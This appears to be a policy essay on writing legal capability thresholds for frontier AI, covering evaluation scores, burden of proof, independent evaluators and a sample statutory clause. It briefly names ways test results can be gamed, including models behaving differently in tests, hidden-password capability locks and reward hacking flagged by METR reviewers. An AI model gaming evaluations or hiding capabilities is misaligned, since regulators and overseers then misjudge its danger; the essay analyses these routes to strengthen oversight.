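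Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In each task, the model received a program's source code, the program itself and a short hint. It had three attempts to exploit a recently disclosed flaw and run code of its choice. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% and that a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%.

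Moonshot removed a whole subject from those stages instead of teaching the model to fail particular test questions, so this probably did reduce the danger, but only slightly. If attempts were independent, the released model would solve 96% of the tasks in six attempts (1 − 0.19<sup>2</sup>), more than the other version solved in three. The true figure would be lower, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, but an attacker can easily make a few more attempts.

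A law with a threshold of 85% on this test would have covered the DeepSeek model and the version of Kimi without the cuts, but exempted the released Kimi, which scored only 4.7 points below the DeepSeek model. A 50% threshold would have covered the released Kimi too, despite Moonshot's cuts.

A definition should be based on the dangerous ability that remains in the released system, not on how much the developer removed. Otherwise a developer could qualify for lighter requirements by training a more dangerous model and then removing part of the danger. The test should also include a serious attempt to restore the missing ability, especially when anyone can download and retrain the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, although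 they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Moonshot made its reductions later in training, so they may be easier to reverse.

Moonshot defended the release partly by saying that the model's hacking ability remained behind that of closed models that had been public for at least three months. That is a reasonable argument about how much one release adds to the danger, but a legal limit based on the same comparison would loosen as companies released more capable models.

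Maier also notes that outsiders can't check the comparison, because Moonshot used an internal test. A regulator would want a second test that covers more than writing exploits. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that British and American government evaluators had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Running both versions of K3.1 Pro through the same attack would show whether the cuts reduced more than the ability to write exploits.

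### Remedies for each route

| Route | Remedy | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the test | Private tasks, replaced after use | Expensive, and a developer that hosts the test can read the tasks in its logs |
| Weak elicitation | A minimum testing effort, and a duty to report the best result from any internal or published test | The minimum goes out of date |
| Favourable tools | One standard setup, plus the developer's own best setup | Twice as much testing |
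| Staying just under the line | Several indicators, any of which is enough, and a lighter duty just below the line | More harmless models covered |
| Behaving differently in tests | A ban on designing for the test, and checks during ordinary use | Inspectors need access to private records of use |
| Splitting the system | Counting parts that work together as one system | Disputes over which parts belong together |
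| Rewriting the threshold | A dated baseline, with looser wording only for models whose training starts later | Mistakes in the old wording last longer |

The duty to report the best result makes evasion harder when a company advertises its scores. A developer that tells customers its model scores 90% can't tell the regulator that it scores 70%. This works best for abilities that customers want, such as coding, and less well for biological weapons, where no developer advertises a high score.

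Private tests make it harder for developers to know in advance whether the law covers them. A regulator can reduce that problem by publishing sample tasks, the scoring method and the threshold.

Using several indicators makes the definition harder to evade, but it also catches more harmless models. If a model counts as dangerous when any one of three independent tests flags it, a developer with a 50% chance of gaming each test has only a 12.5% chance of gaming all three. But if each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, the three together flag about 14%. Scores on AI tests tend to rise together, so in practice both effects would be smaller.

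### Anti-avoidance clauses

Drafters cannot anticipate every way to evade a definition, a problem tax law has faced for much longer. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted to receive valuable shares from her company without paying the tax on a dividend. She created a second company, passed the shares through it and dissolved it six days later. Each step matched the statute's wording on corporate reorganisations, but the Supreme Court refused to treat the transaction as a reorganisation because the second company had no business purpose.

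Congress put a version of this principle into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

A drafter shouldn't copy tax law's test of purpose into an AI law. The government doesn't want people to rearrange their affairs just to pay less tax, but it does want developers to make models less dangerous, even if their only motive is to avoid a legal duty. If Moonshot had removed its hacking data only to get below a legal threshold, the reduction would have been just as useful. The clause should therefore depend on the effect of a change: "The regulator shall disregard any change that lowers a measured result without a comparable reduction in what the system can do."

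That wording would cover a hidden password, a deliberately poor harness and a system split in two. It would also have covered a chip like the A800, whose slower connections reduced its measured speed by a third but left it nearly as useful for training. "Comparable" is uncertain in the same way as "substantially similar" in the drug analogue law, so the clause is much safer in a law that imposes civil duties than in one that creates a crime.

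### Whether a broad standard would work better

If the law needs a clause against evasion anyway, a legislature might do better to drop the numbers and regulate any model that "poses a substantial risk of severe harm". Companies could not then design products to fall just below a numerical threshold. A rule against exporting chips "useful for training advanced AI" would probably have covered the A800 from its release. David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that broad anti-abuse standards can also keep a law simpler, because without them taxpayers seek out rare cases that the rules handle poorly, and lawmakers have to keep adding rules to cover those cases.

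But a broad standard lets developers dispute what the rule means instead of changing what is measured. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI could argue about the meaning of its own safeguards clause without lowering a score or changing the model. Changing a score takes engineering work and often leaves evidence, such as a chip with a slower connection. Adopting a convenient reading takes only a legal opinion, which costs about the same whether a model is slightly or far above the level the legislature had in mind. A vague standard may therefore fail even for the most dangerous models, whereas a gamed numerical threshold fails mostly for models close to it.

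For most duties, a drafter should use the numerical threshold as the ordinary trigger and keep the broad clause for models that escape it. Under the broad clause, as under a superintelligence ban, developers should be penalized only for what they do after a written warning. The regulator can still act against one evasive product within weeks, whereas the chip agency took a year to replace its rule.

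## Deciding who measures, who must prove it, and how the text is revised

Before a regulator can send a developer such a warning, the law must specify who judges the model and how strong the evidence must be. Those choices can change which models a definition covers even if the wording and the test results stay the same.

Suppose a clause covers any model with a 50% time horizon above a stated number of hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. Whether the clause covers the model depends on who has to prove what:

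| Threshold | Regulator must show the capability clearly | More likely than not | Developer must rule it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 8 hours | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 24 hours | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 80 hours | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

For a model measured this imprecisely, moving the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer has the same effect as dividing the threshold by about twelve. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, models take about 16 months to improve that much.

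### When nobody can rule the capability out

OpenAI took the burden of proof on itself with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that level out.

No test can prove that an ability is absent, so every model could have failed this standard. OpenAI made it workable with three tests, each matched to a skill that past severe attacks had required: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It considered excellent results on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, so falling short on one was enough to clear a model. GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the required consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

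The difference between the two models may have been small. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI used for consistency, the newer model scored 90% and the older one 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges, so the three-point gap is about one challenge. OpenAI's leaders also considered other evidence, so that challenge may not have decided the outcome, but a statute that uses such tests should require enough tasks that no single one could.

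A scoring rule can shift the burden of proof too. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't hide an ability. A model that answers half the questions correctly and refuses 30% would score 80% under this rule, and 50% if refusals counted as failures.

How much doubt should be enough depends on the duty. Let *q* be the probability that a model has the capability, *C* the cost of imposing the duty on a harmless model, and *H* the expected harm from leaving a dangerous one alone. If the duty would prevent the harm, it is worth imposing when:

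*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose *H* is $190 million. Monitoring that costs $10 million is justified once *q* passes 5%, while a ban that costs $200 million is justified only once *q* passes 51%. A legislature could use one capability definition for both, and require monitoring when the developer can't rule the capability out but a ban only when the capability is more likely present than absent.

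Developers hold most of the evidence, which is another reason to give them the burden of proof. Doing so also removes their incentive to avoid testing, because an untested model stays covered by the law.

The statute should expressly place the burden of proof on the developer, because American courts may otherwise leave it with the government. In 1978 the workplace safety agency, OSHA, cut the limit on benzene in air from ten parts per million to one, assuming that no level was safe. The Supreme Court set the new limit aside in 1980. Four justices reasoned that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk, though it could use cautious assumptions and didn't need scientific certainty. Drug law places the burden on the company because Congress wrote it that way. Since 1962 a company has had to give the Food and Drug Administration substantial evidence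 that a new drug works before selling it.

A legislature has less freedom when writing a criminal law, because prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. It can still criminalize releasing a model without completing the required assessment, which prosecutors can prove without showing what the model can do.

### The developer as judge

Under most safety frameworks, the company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. The officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear.

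The policy requires outside review of a risk report when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions would stop a reader from judging the conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research organisation, calls this threshold "a very high bar". The rule is flawed because a company that wrongly decides its model hasn't crossed the threshold also escapes the required outside review of that decision.

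The Long-Term Benefit Trust partly fixes this. The trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, help choose its directors. Since April 2026 they have been able to request an outside review whatever the company has concluded, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. But a review they request may stay private, and the trustees don't decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic needs their approval for the risk report itself only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

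### An evaluator with negotiated access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a larger role for outsiders. The company began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October and also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators who understand how capability tests go wrong and who hold no equity in the company they assess.

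An equity rule alone doesn't make an evaluator independent. Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. Income from the partnership may be too small a share of Accenture's revenue to matter, but a statute should set a limit on such income rather than let the developer that hires the evaluator decide how much is acceptable.

A company that grants access voluntarily also sets the conditions. Anthropic could redact METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace, but METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. A law could guarantee every evaluator that right and prevent developers from ending an evaluator's access because of an unwelcome finding.

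The companies' proposals for legislation leave much of this open. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) would have each frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, but someone would still have to define "qualified". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for specifying the pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than measurement methods, threshold definitions or the institutions that would do the assessing.

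### The EU's regulator

A regulator can demand access instead of negotiating for it. The EU AI Act gives this role to the Commission, acting through its AI Office, and sets different burdens of proof at different stages.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model meets the compute presumption. If the provider contests the presumption, it bears the burden of proof. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel must give facts and reasons for the alert. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code.

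After an alert, the Commission still decides whether to classify the model. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. Weak evidence can therefore start an inquiry but can't settle its result, which suits a capability that is hard to measure. This arrangement depends on the Commission having staff who can run a test as well as the developer can.

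### Blocking power and a waiting period

Amodei proposed five elements for American legislation in November 2026: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that he suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases, and having developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

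The burden of proof matters most for the power to block a release. If officials must prove danger first, the developer may release the model before they finish. If the developer must prove safety, a slow agency can keep a harmless model off the market indefinitely. American merger law offers a compromise. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and the government must go to court to stop the deal. A waiting period for AI models could give officials time to test them before having to prove danger.

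Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and thinks developers need to stop altogether. He supposes runaway self-improvement might take six more model generations. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

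The waiting period needs its own capability definition. Anthropic's version applies after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". A developer could release many small improvements and argue that none advanced the frontier, or keep training a model so that the wait never began. A statute could compare each new model with the strongest one that has completed a wait, and start the new wait when the developer first wants to use the model for research.

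David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large laboratories can absorb these fixed costs, but that the costs don't work for the "long tail of small custom models". He is right up to a point, since a $5 million evaluation would cost 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 50% for one with $10 million.

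Limiting the law to large developers answers most of this objection, but it would miss dangerous small models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry particularly about models that anyone can download and modify. Publicly funding evaluations of small developers' models would reduce those developers' costs without exempting them from the law.

Capture can also happen through the definition itself. If a statute adopts a large developer's internal test, that developer already knows the tasks and has the tools, while its rivals start from nothing. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, Sacks argued that ensuring safety was up to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His alternative has the same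 problem, because it would leave each company to judge itself.

### Keeping the text current

The EU AI Act lets the Commission update parts of the law through delegated acts, which are binding rules that the legislature has empowered it to make. The Commission can change the compute threshold, add benchmarks and indicators, and update the criteria in Annex XIII. It could therefore explain what "level of autonomy" means in that annex without a new statute. It can't change the law's essential elements this way, because the EU treaties reserve those to the legislature. Replacing the relative definition of "high-impact capabilities" with a fixed list of dangerous abilities would probably change an essential element.

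Parliament and the governments in the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and can extend this to six. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.6-fold in six, so the Commission should choose a number that will be appropriate when the act takes effect.

California's process is weaker because its Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass as amendments. Under SB 53, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. These are good criteria for a capability definition too, but the three terms concern compute and revenue, not capabilities.

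A sunset clause ends a provision on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. The draft House bill that Roll Call described would put a three-year sunset on pre-emption. Sunsets force a review, but they don't guarantee a better text. Congress repeatedly extended the temporary ban on fentanyl-related substances before making it permanent, and it let the 1994 ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004. For a dangerous capability, the numerical threshold should expire while the legal duty stays in force. For example, if an eight-hour threshold expired after a year without a replacement, the regulator could set a temporary one.

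### Citing an outside standard

A legislature could instead refer to a technical standard that an outside body maintains. It then has to choose between citing a specific edition, which goes out of date, and citing the standard "as amended", which lets that body change the law.

American federal agencies generally can't write rules that automatically adopt later editions of a publication. When an agency incorporates a publication into a rule, the reference covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved, and adopting a later one takes a new rule. Congress has more freedom to let a law follow later editions, but the Supreme Court held in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) that Congress can't give private parties regulatory power over an industry. Private bodies may still advise. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which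 a private company prepares the financial projections, because the federal agency makes the final decision.

The agency must have real control over rules that a private body writes. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write horse-racing rules and let the Federal Trade Commission reject them only if they conflicted with the statute. Six weeks later Congress gave the commission the power to change the rules itself.

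Many state courts have refused to let a statute adopt future editions of a private code. California's Supreme Court was more permissive in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), which concerned a proposal to pay one city's firefighters at least the average paid in Los Angeles. The minimum would change without a new vote, but Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay, which protected the smaller city.

A private benchmark often lacks that protection. Its owner may depend on developers for money or access. OpenAI, for example, paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems. The owner can also withdraw support for the test or revise it for good scientific reasons, as METR did in a revision that raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by more than half. Naming the current version in law would keep a bad test in use, but adopting every revision automatically would let the owner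 move a company in or out of regulation.

The EU's tobacco law shows a further difficulty with relying on private standards. It limits tar and nicotine levels and requires measurement by methods from ISO, a private standards body. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation objected that smokers' fingers and lips cover tiny holes in cigarette filters that ISO's smoking machines leave open, so people inhale more than the machines record. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the law's reference to the ISO methods. Because the EU hadn't published the methods in its official journal, the Court held that they bound tobacco companies with access to them but not the public generally.

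Capability tests are harder to publish, because developers can train on any task the regulator releases. The statute should therefore describe the properties a test must have and let a public agency adopt a dated version of the test by rule. The agency can withhold most of the tasks from the public and share them only with evaluators and, under seal, with a court.

### What a reviewing court needs

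A developer will eventually challenge a decision that its model has crossed a threshold. Even after *Loper Bright*, an American court gives some deference to the agency's technical judgement, especially for predictions at the limits of science. It generally judges the decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so officials can't make up for an inadequate record during the lawsuit.

The record should first describe the method in enough detail for the developer to criticise it. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent back dust limits for cement plants because the government had not disclosed details of the supporting tests until after it made the rule. For an AI model, those details include the tools, the number of attempts, the token budget and any tasks left out. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation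 techniques, and a court would need to know about such gaps before relying on a low score.

Along with the test method, the record should identify the exact model parameters, the scaffold, the active safeguards, and the edition of the test. Otherwise, a company can reply that officials tested a different system from the one it released.

Officials should also record the uncertainty, including results from other reasonable methods, and state which burden of proof they applied. A court can conclude little about an eight-hour threshold from a finding that Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon unless the record gives the interval and states whether the developer or the regulator bears the risk of error. Where evidence is secret, the public version can list what it omits, as METR did in its assessment.

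A regulator's reasons have to connect the evidence to the decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a car safety rule partly because officials hadn't explained why they didn't require airbags instead. A regulator that relies on one test should similarly explain why it discounted another with a conflicting result.

European courts ask for much the same. In a 1991 case, the Technical University of Munich wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free, and the Commission refused because it thought a European instrument was equivalent. The Court of Justice annulled the decision because the Commission's expert group lacked the necessary scientific knowledge, the university had no chance to put its case to the group, and the Commission's reasons were inadequate. A regulator comparing two AI models should record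 who on its panel has experience testing such systems and let the developer respond before it decides.

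## A sample clause drafted and tested

The clause below is an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it. It belongs to a civil statute that requires outside review before a developer puts a powerful model to wider use:

> A developer must obtain an outside review of a covered model before allowing its wider use. Wider use means use by anyone who is not testing the model, including the developer's own staff.

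A review costs money and delays a release, but a developer whose model turns out to be harmless can still release it. The definition of "covered model" can therefore be broad enough to include some harmless models. Here are three ways to write it.

The bare standard covers any model "able to carry out extended projects without human help". The bare number covers any model with "a 50% time horizon of eight hours or more". The last version is a standard with a rebuttable presumption, meaning that certain evidence brings a model under the law unless the developer proves otherwise:

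> 1. This Act covers a model if one or more copies of it, working together or separately, can complete software or security projects that take a human expert about eight hours, without human help and whether or not anyone permits it.
> 2. The regulator shall presume that the Act covers a model if any of these is true:
>    - (a) On the test edition that the regulator has adopted, the central estimate of the model's 50% time horizon is eight hours or more.
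>    - (b) On the longest tasks in that test, the model does at least as well as a reference model that the regulator has named.
>    - (c) The model has completed, without human help, a project that independent experts judge would take one person at least 40 hours.
>    - (d) Training the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer has not run the adopted test.
> 3. The developer may rebut the presumption by showing that the model more likely than not fails most projects of about eight hours, even with the best tools and computing budget available to the developer. The regulator shall decide within 30 days and give reasons.
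> 4. The regulator may apply the Act to any other model that meets paragraph 1 by giving the developer written notice with reasons.

The compute figure in 2(d) exempts small models from the presumption. Without it, a company that had never run the test on its spam filter would need an outside review.

### Two models under three versions

The table below applies the three versions to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

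| Evidence | Bare standard | Bare number | Presumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, central estimate (12 hours) | Unclear | Covered | Presumed covered |
| Opus 4.6, lower end of interval (5.3 hours) | Unclear | Not covered | Presumed covered, with some evidence for a rebuttal |
| Opus 4.6, private tasks only (7 hours 11 minutes) | Unclear | Not covered | Presumed covered, with some evidence for a rebuttal |
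| Mythos Preview, lower end of interval (8.5 hours) | Probably covered | Covered | Presumed covered |
| Mythos Preview, if the line were 24 hours | Probably covered | No answer | Presumed covered if it matches the reference model |
| A large model that nobody has tested | Unclear | No answer | Presumed covered |

The result for Mythos at eight hours is less certain than it looks, because METR's interval leaves out the noise in its human completion times. The rough 30% correction for that noise would lower the bottom of the interval to about six hours. The central estimate is still well above eight hours, but a law that required the lower end to exceed eight hours might not cover even Mythos.

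A bare threshold of 24 hours could not be measured reliably, because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite at the time took 16 hours or more. A model that solves two of those five scores 40% on them, and one that solves three scores 60%, so a single task could decide whether a model appears to pass the 50% mark. METR declined to give precise figures in this range. It has since added longer tasks, but a statute passed in the spring of 2026 would have named the old suite.

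The Decoder also quotes METR's view that the old suite "could still distinguish a much more capable model" from the best public ones. This supports the comparison in 2(b), since evaluators may be able to tell that one model is stronger than another long after they can no longer measure the difference in hours.

### Attacking the bare standard

The bare standard matches the danger most closely, at least on paper. It covers both a model that can run a fraud for months and one that can attack a network, and it will still describe the danger after today's tests are out of date. But nobody can measure whether a model meets it, because "extended" doesn't specify a length of time.

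A developer's best argument that the clause is vague would start with the evaluators' own words. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the time-horizon method's main authors wrote that the horizon "is not the length of time AIs can work independently". If an agent takes two hours to do work that would take an expert 12, it is unclear whether the project was "extended". The developer could also cite *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which found no clear consensus among specialists on which capabilities an AI system needs to cause a loss of control, or on the level at which they become dangerous.

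A court would probably still uphold the clause in a civil statute, but the developer may not mind losing, because it only needs a reading it can defend until its model is on sale.

A developer could also evade the clause easily by having an employee answer one question a day from the agent, then saying that every project had human help.

### Attacking the bare number

A judge can compare a result with the eight-hour threshold, but the result depends on which tasks someone chooses to count. In its March 2026 research note, METR wrote that using only private tasks "would have been a reasonable modelling approach". A developer could therefore test Opus 4.6 on only private tasks, honestly report 7 hours 11 minutes, and release the model unchanged without a review.

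The same fact gives the developer its best argument that the clause is too vague. If the regulator sued, the developer would point out that the statute names no task suite, field or method of analysis, and that different reasonable choices of these put the same model on different sides of the threshold. This argument is surprisingly good, given that the clause consists mostly of a number. The legislature could answer it by specifying all three in the statute.

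Even a fully specified number depends partly on human judgement. METR says it checks runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without properly doing the task. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score. This is good practice, but changing a few scores on the longest tasks could move a model across the threshold, so a court would need to see the reviewers' decisions.

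The number also exists only if somebody runs the test. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and it doesn't promise to cover every notable model. After its May 2026 update, its page still listed Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as having no measured time horizon. A statute that relied on METR's published figures would have left all three outside the law, or in doubt, for reasons unrelated to their abilities. The statute therefore has to require the developer to have the model tested.

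The number tracks the danger of cyberattacks reasonably well, but most other dangers poorly. It would miss a specialised system that is dangerous in one field but mediocre at software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which discusses what should trigger an outside audit, acknowledges the same weakness in its own definition of frontier AI. That definition is based on general capabilities, so it can miss a system trained on unusual data.

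### Attacking the presumption

The adopted test gives 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so the presumption applies and the developer has to act. That duty no longer depends on the choice among METR's conflicting analyses, though the developer can use the other analyses as evidence in a rebuttal.

The rebuttal would be a close call. The developer could cite the private-task figure and the correction for noise. The regulator could cite the central estimate and the evidence that METR underestimates how long humans take on tasks that many people fail. It could also cite Epoch AI's test, in which Opus 4.6 rebuilt a program alone. That meets indicator 2(c) because the work would probably take an engineer weeks. If the regulator finds the evidence evenly balanced, the developer loses, because paragraph 3 puts the burden of proof on the developer. That seems the right way to break a tie when the duty at stake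 is to get a review.

If paragraph 3 said "projects of eight hours or more" instead of "about eight hours", the developer could rebut the presumption with the same estimate that created it. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 56% chance of success at eight hours, 50% at 12 and 37% at 30, so the model would fail most projects across that range unless nearly all of them were close to eight hours.

A developer would attack "about eight hours" and "best tools" as vague. But these words matter only in a rebuttal, and the developer can check most of the indicators in advance. Paragraph 4 is more open to the objection because it lets the regulator apply the clause to a model that meets none of the indicators. Requiring written notice answers most of that objection, since the developer has no duties under paragraph 4 until the notice arrives.

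The duty begins with wider use, which the clause defines as use by anyone "who is not testing the model". A company could therefore call its first 50,000 customers testers and never begin wider use. This is the best evasion because it works even if the model meets the definition. The drafter should cap the number of testers at, say, 200 and exclude anyone who pays. Hiding the ability is harder here than under the bare number, because a developer that keeps its test scores low can still trigger 2(c) by advertising that its agents finish weeks of work alone.

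This protection has a price:

- Expense: METR's test takes more than 1,000 runs for one model. Testing a reference model alongside it could double that, and 2(c) needs a panel of experts as well.
- Delay: Two weeks of testing and 30 days for a rebuttal add up to about six weeks before the review even starts. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grow by about a quarter in that time. A developer that accepts the presumption saves the 30 days.
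- Discretion: The regulator chooses the test, names the reference model and judges the rebuttal. If it names a weak reference model, the Act will cover almost everything. The statute could limit the choice to models that an earlier review found to need extra safeguards.

These burdens are justified for an outside review, which can cost a great deal and delay an important product. They would be excessive for a one-page notice to the regulator, where a legislature could use the bare number with a named test and accept some errors.

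### A twofold line for research automation

The same exercise works for a clause on AI research automation, except that the clause should cover developers instead of models. A version with only a standard might cover any developer whose AI systems "greatly accelerate" its research, while one with only a number might cover any developer that improves its models at least twice as fast as it did in a stated earlier period.

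METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, so the company would fall just below a simple threshold of two. But METR's range extended well above and below two, so a lawyer for either side could cite a credible figure.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a common procedure for this kind of threshold in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. An evaluator quantifies AI progress, sets a baseline trend, and then decides whether a model breaks it. They think this procedure already covers the language used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sharing it would make the companies' figures easier to compare, but METR's later assessment of Anthropic followed much the same steps and still left a wide range.

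A presumption could start at 1.5 instead of two. The developer could rebut it with records showing that the true factor was below 1.5 or that AI had contributed little. METR's 1.9 and the forum user's 1.63 would trigger the presumption, but the 1.4 from all developers' models would not. The lower threshold would make the result depend less on the method, but the result would still be uncertain. The legislature could keep the threshold of two for heavier duties. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly argues that a government project should require reports at levels below those at which risks become unacceptable.

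A regulator that doubts a time horizon can run more tasks, but here the evidence for a rebuttal is in the developer's own records. The clause therefore has to give reviewers access to those records, including the kind of material that Anthropic redacted from METR's published assessment.

### A checklist for any capability definition

1. What duty does the definition trigger, and what does a mistake in each direction cost?
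2. Which harm is it meant to prevent, and would it cover a specialised system that could cause that harm?
3. Does it describe what the system can do, whatever anyone permits, with the tools and number of copies that people will really use?
4. When two competent evaluators apply it to a real model, do they get the same legal result?
5. Does it identify the test, including the edition, tools, computing budget and success rate, or say who will?
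6. What happens if nobody has run the test, or if models have outgrown it?
7. Who has to prove what, and who wins a tie?
8. What is the cheapest way to escape the duty, and would that make the system any safer?
9. Can a developer tell before it acts whether the law applies?
10. Who decides, and can a court see the evidence?
11. When does each number expire, and who replaces it?

Published guidance is most useful on the questions about measurement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on whether their thresholds are quantitative and match the tests they run, a criterion close to question 5. It criticises Anthropic's 2025 policy for defining its upper research threshold quite precisely without saying how the company would measure it.

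Anterola and colleagues use three criteria from earlier work on risk modelling to choose a test. An indicator should be unsaturated (models haven't already reached the top of the scale), validated by the wider community, and relevant to the risk. METR's old suite meets the first criterion at eight hours but barely at 24. Anterola and colleagues also give a biological example of the problem behind question 4. In Anthropic's trials of how much its models helped experts, the measured benefit rose from 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, just short of a preset twofold signal. Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the difference may have been noise. The paper concludes that the evidence can't yet support a numerical threshold for biological risk, and a drafter should be willing to conclude the same.

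Nguyen and Fithian ask five questions about measures like the time horizon. The first three are whether the tasks represent real work, whether one score for difficulty and one for ability describe the results well, and whether human time means the same thing across tasks. Their analysis assumes good answers to these and addresses the other two, which are whether human time predicts success and whether equal steps on the scale represent equal gains. A legislature can't assume that the tasks represent real work, because the link between the test and the danger depends on it.

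In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum compared several kinds of threshold but did not settle how to decide whether a model has crossed one or how to use different kinds together. Questions 4 to 7 are mostly about these two problems. The Forum's later guidance includes *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which describes an emerging industry consensus on one core biological threshold and gives initial advice on the evidence for it.

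In its June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum also describes two thresholds used in sequence. The first is for identifying an ability that could enable extreme harm, and the second is for deciding whether the safeguards make the model acceptable to train further or release. The sample clause contains only the first. It sends a model to outside review but doesn't specify what result would allow wider use, which is a gap under question 1. The statute needs a second standard for the reviewers to apply, and it needs to give someone the power to act on their findings.

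The EU's Code of Practice is the nearest thing to official guidance, and it contains a capability definition that the checklist can test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a developer need not follow the Code's security commitment for a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download, probably because stealing a model gains little if a better one is free. But the wording doesn't specify which capabilities must be inferior. A model could be worse than a free rival at most things but better at breaking into networks, and two evaluators could disagree in good faith about whether the exemption applies. Adding "in every capability relevant to the systemic risks identified for the model" would remove most of this ambiguity.
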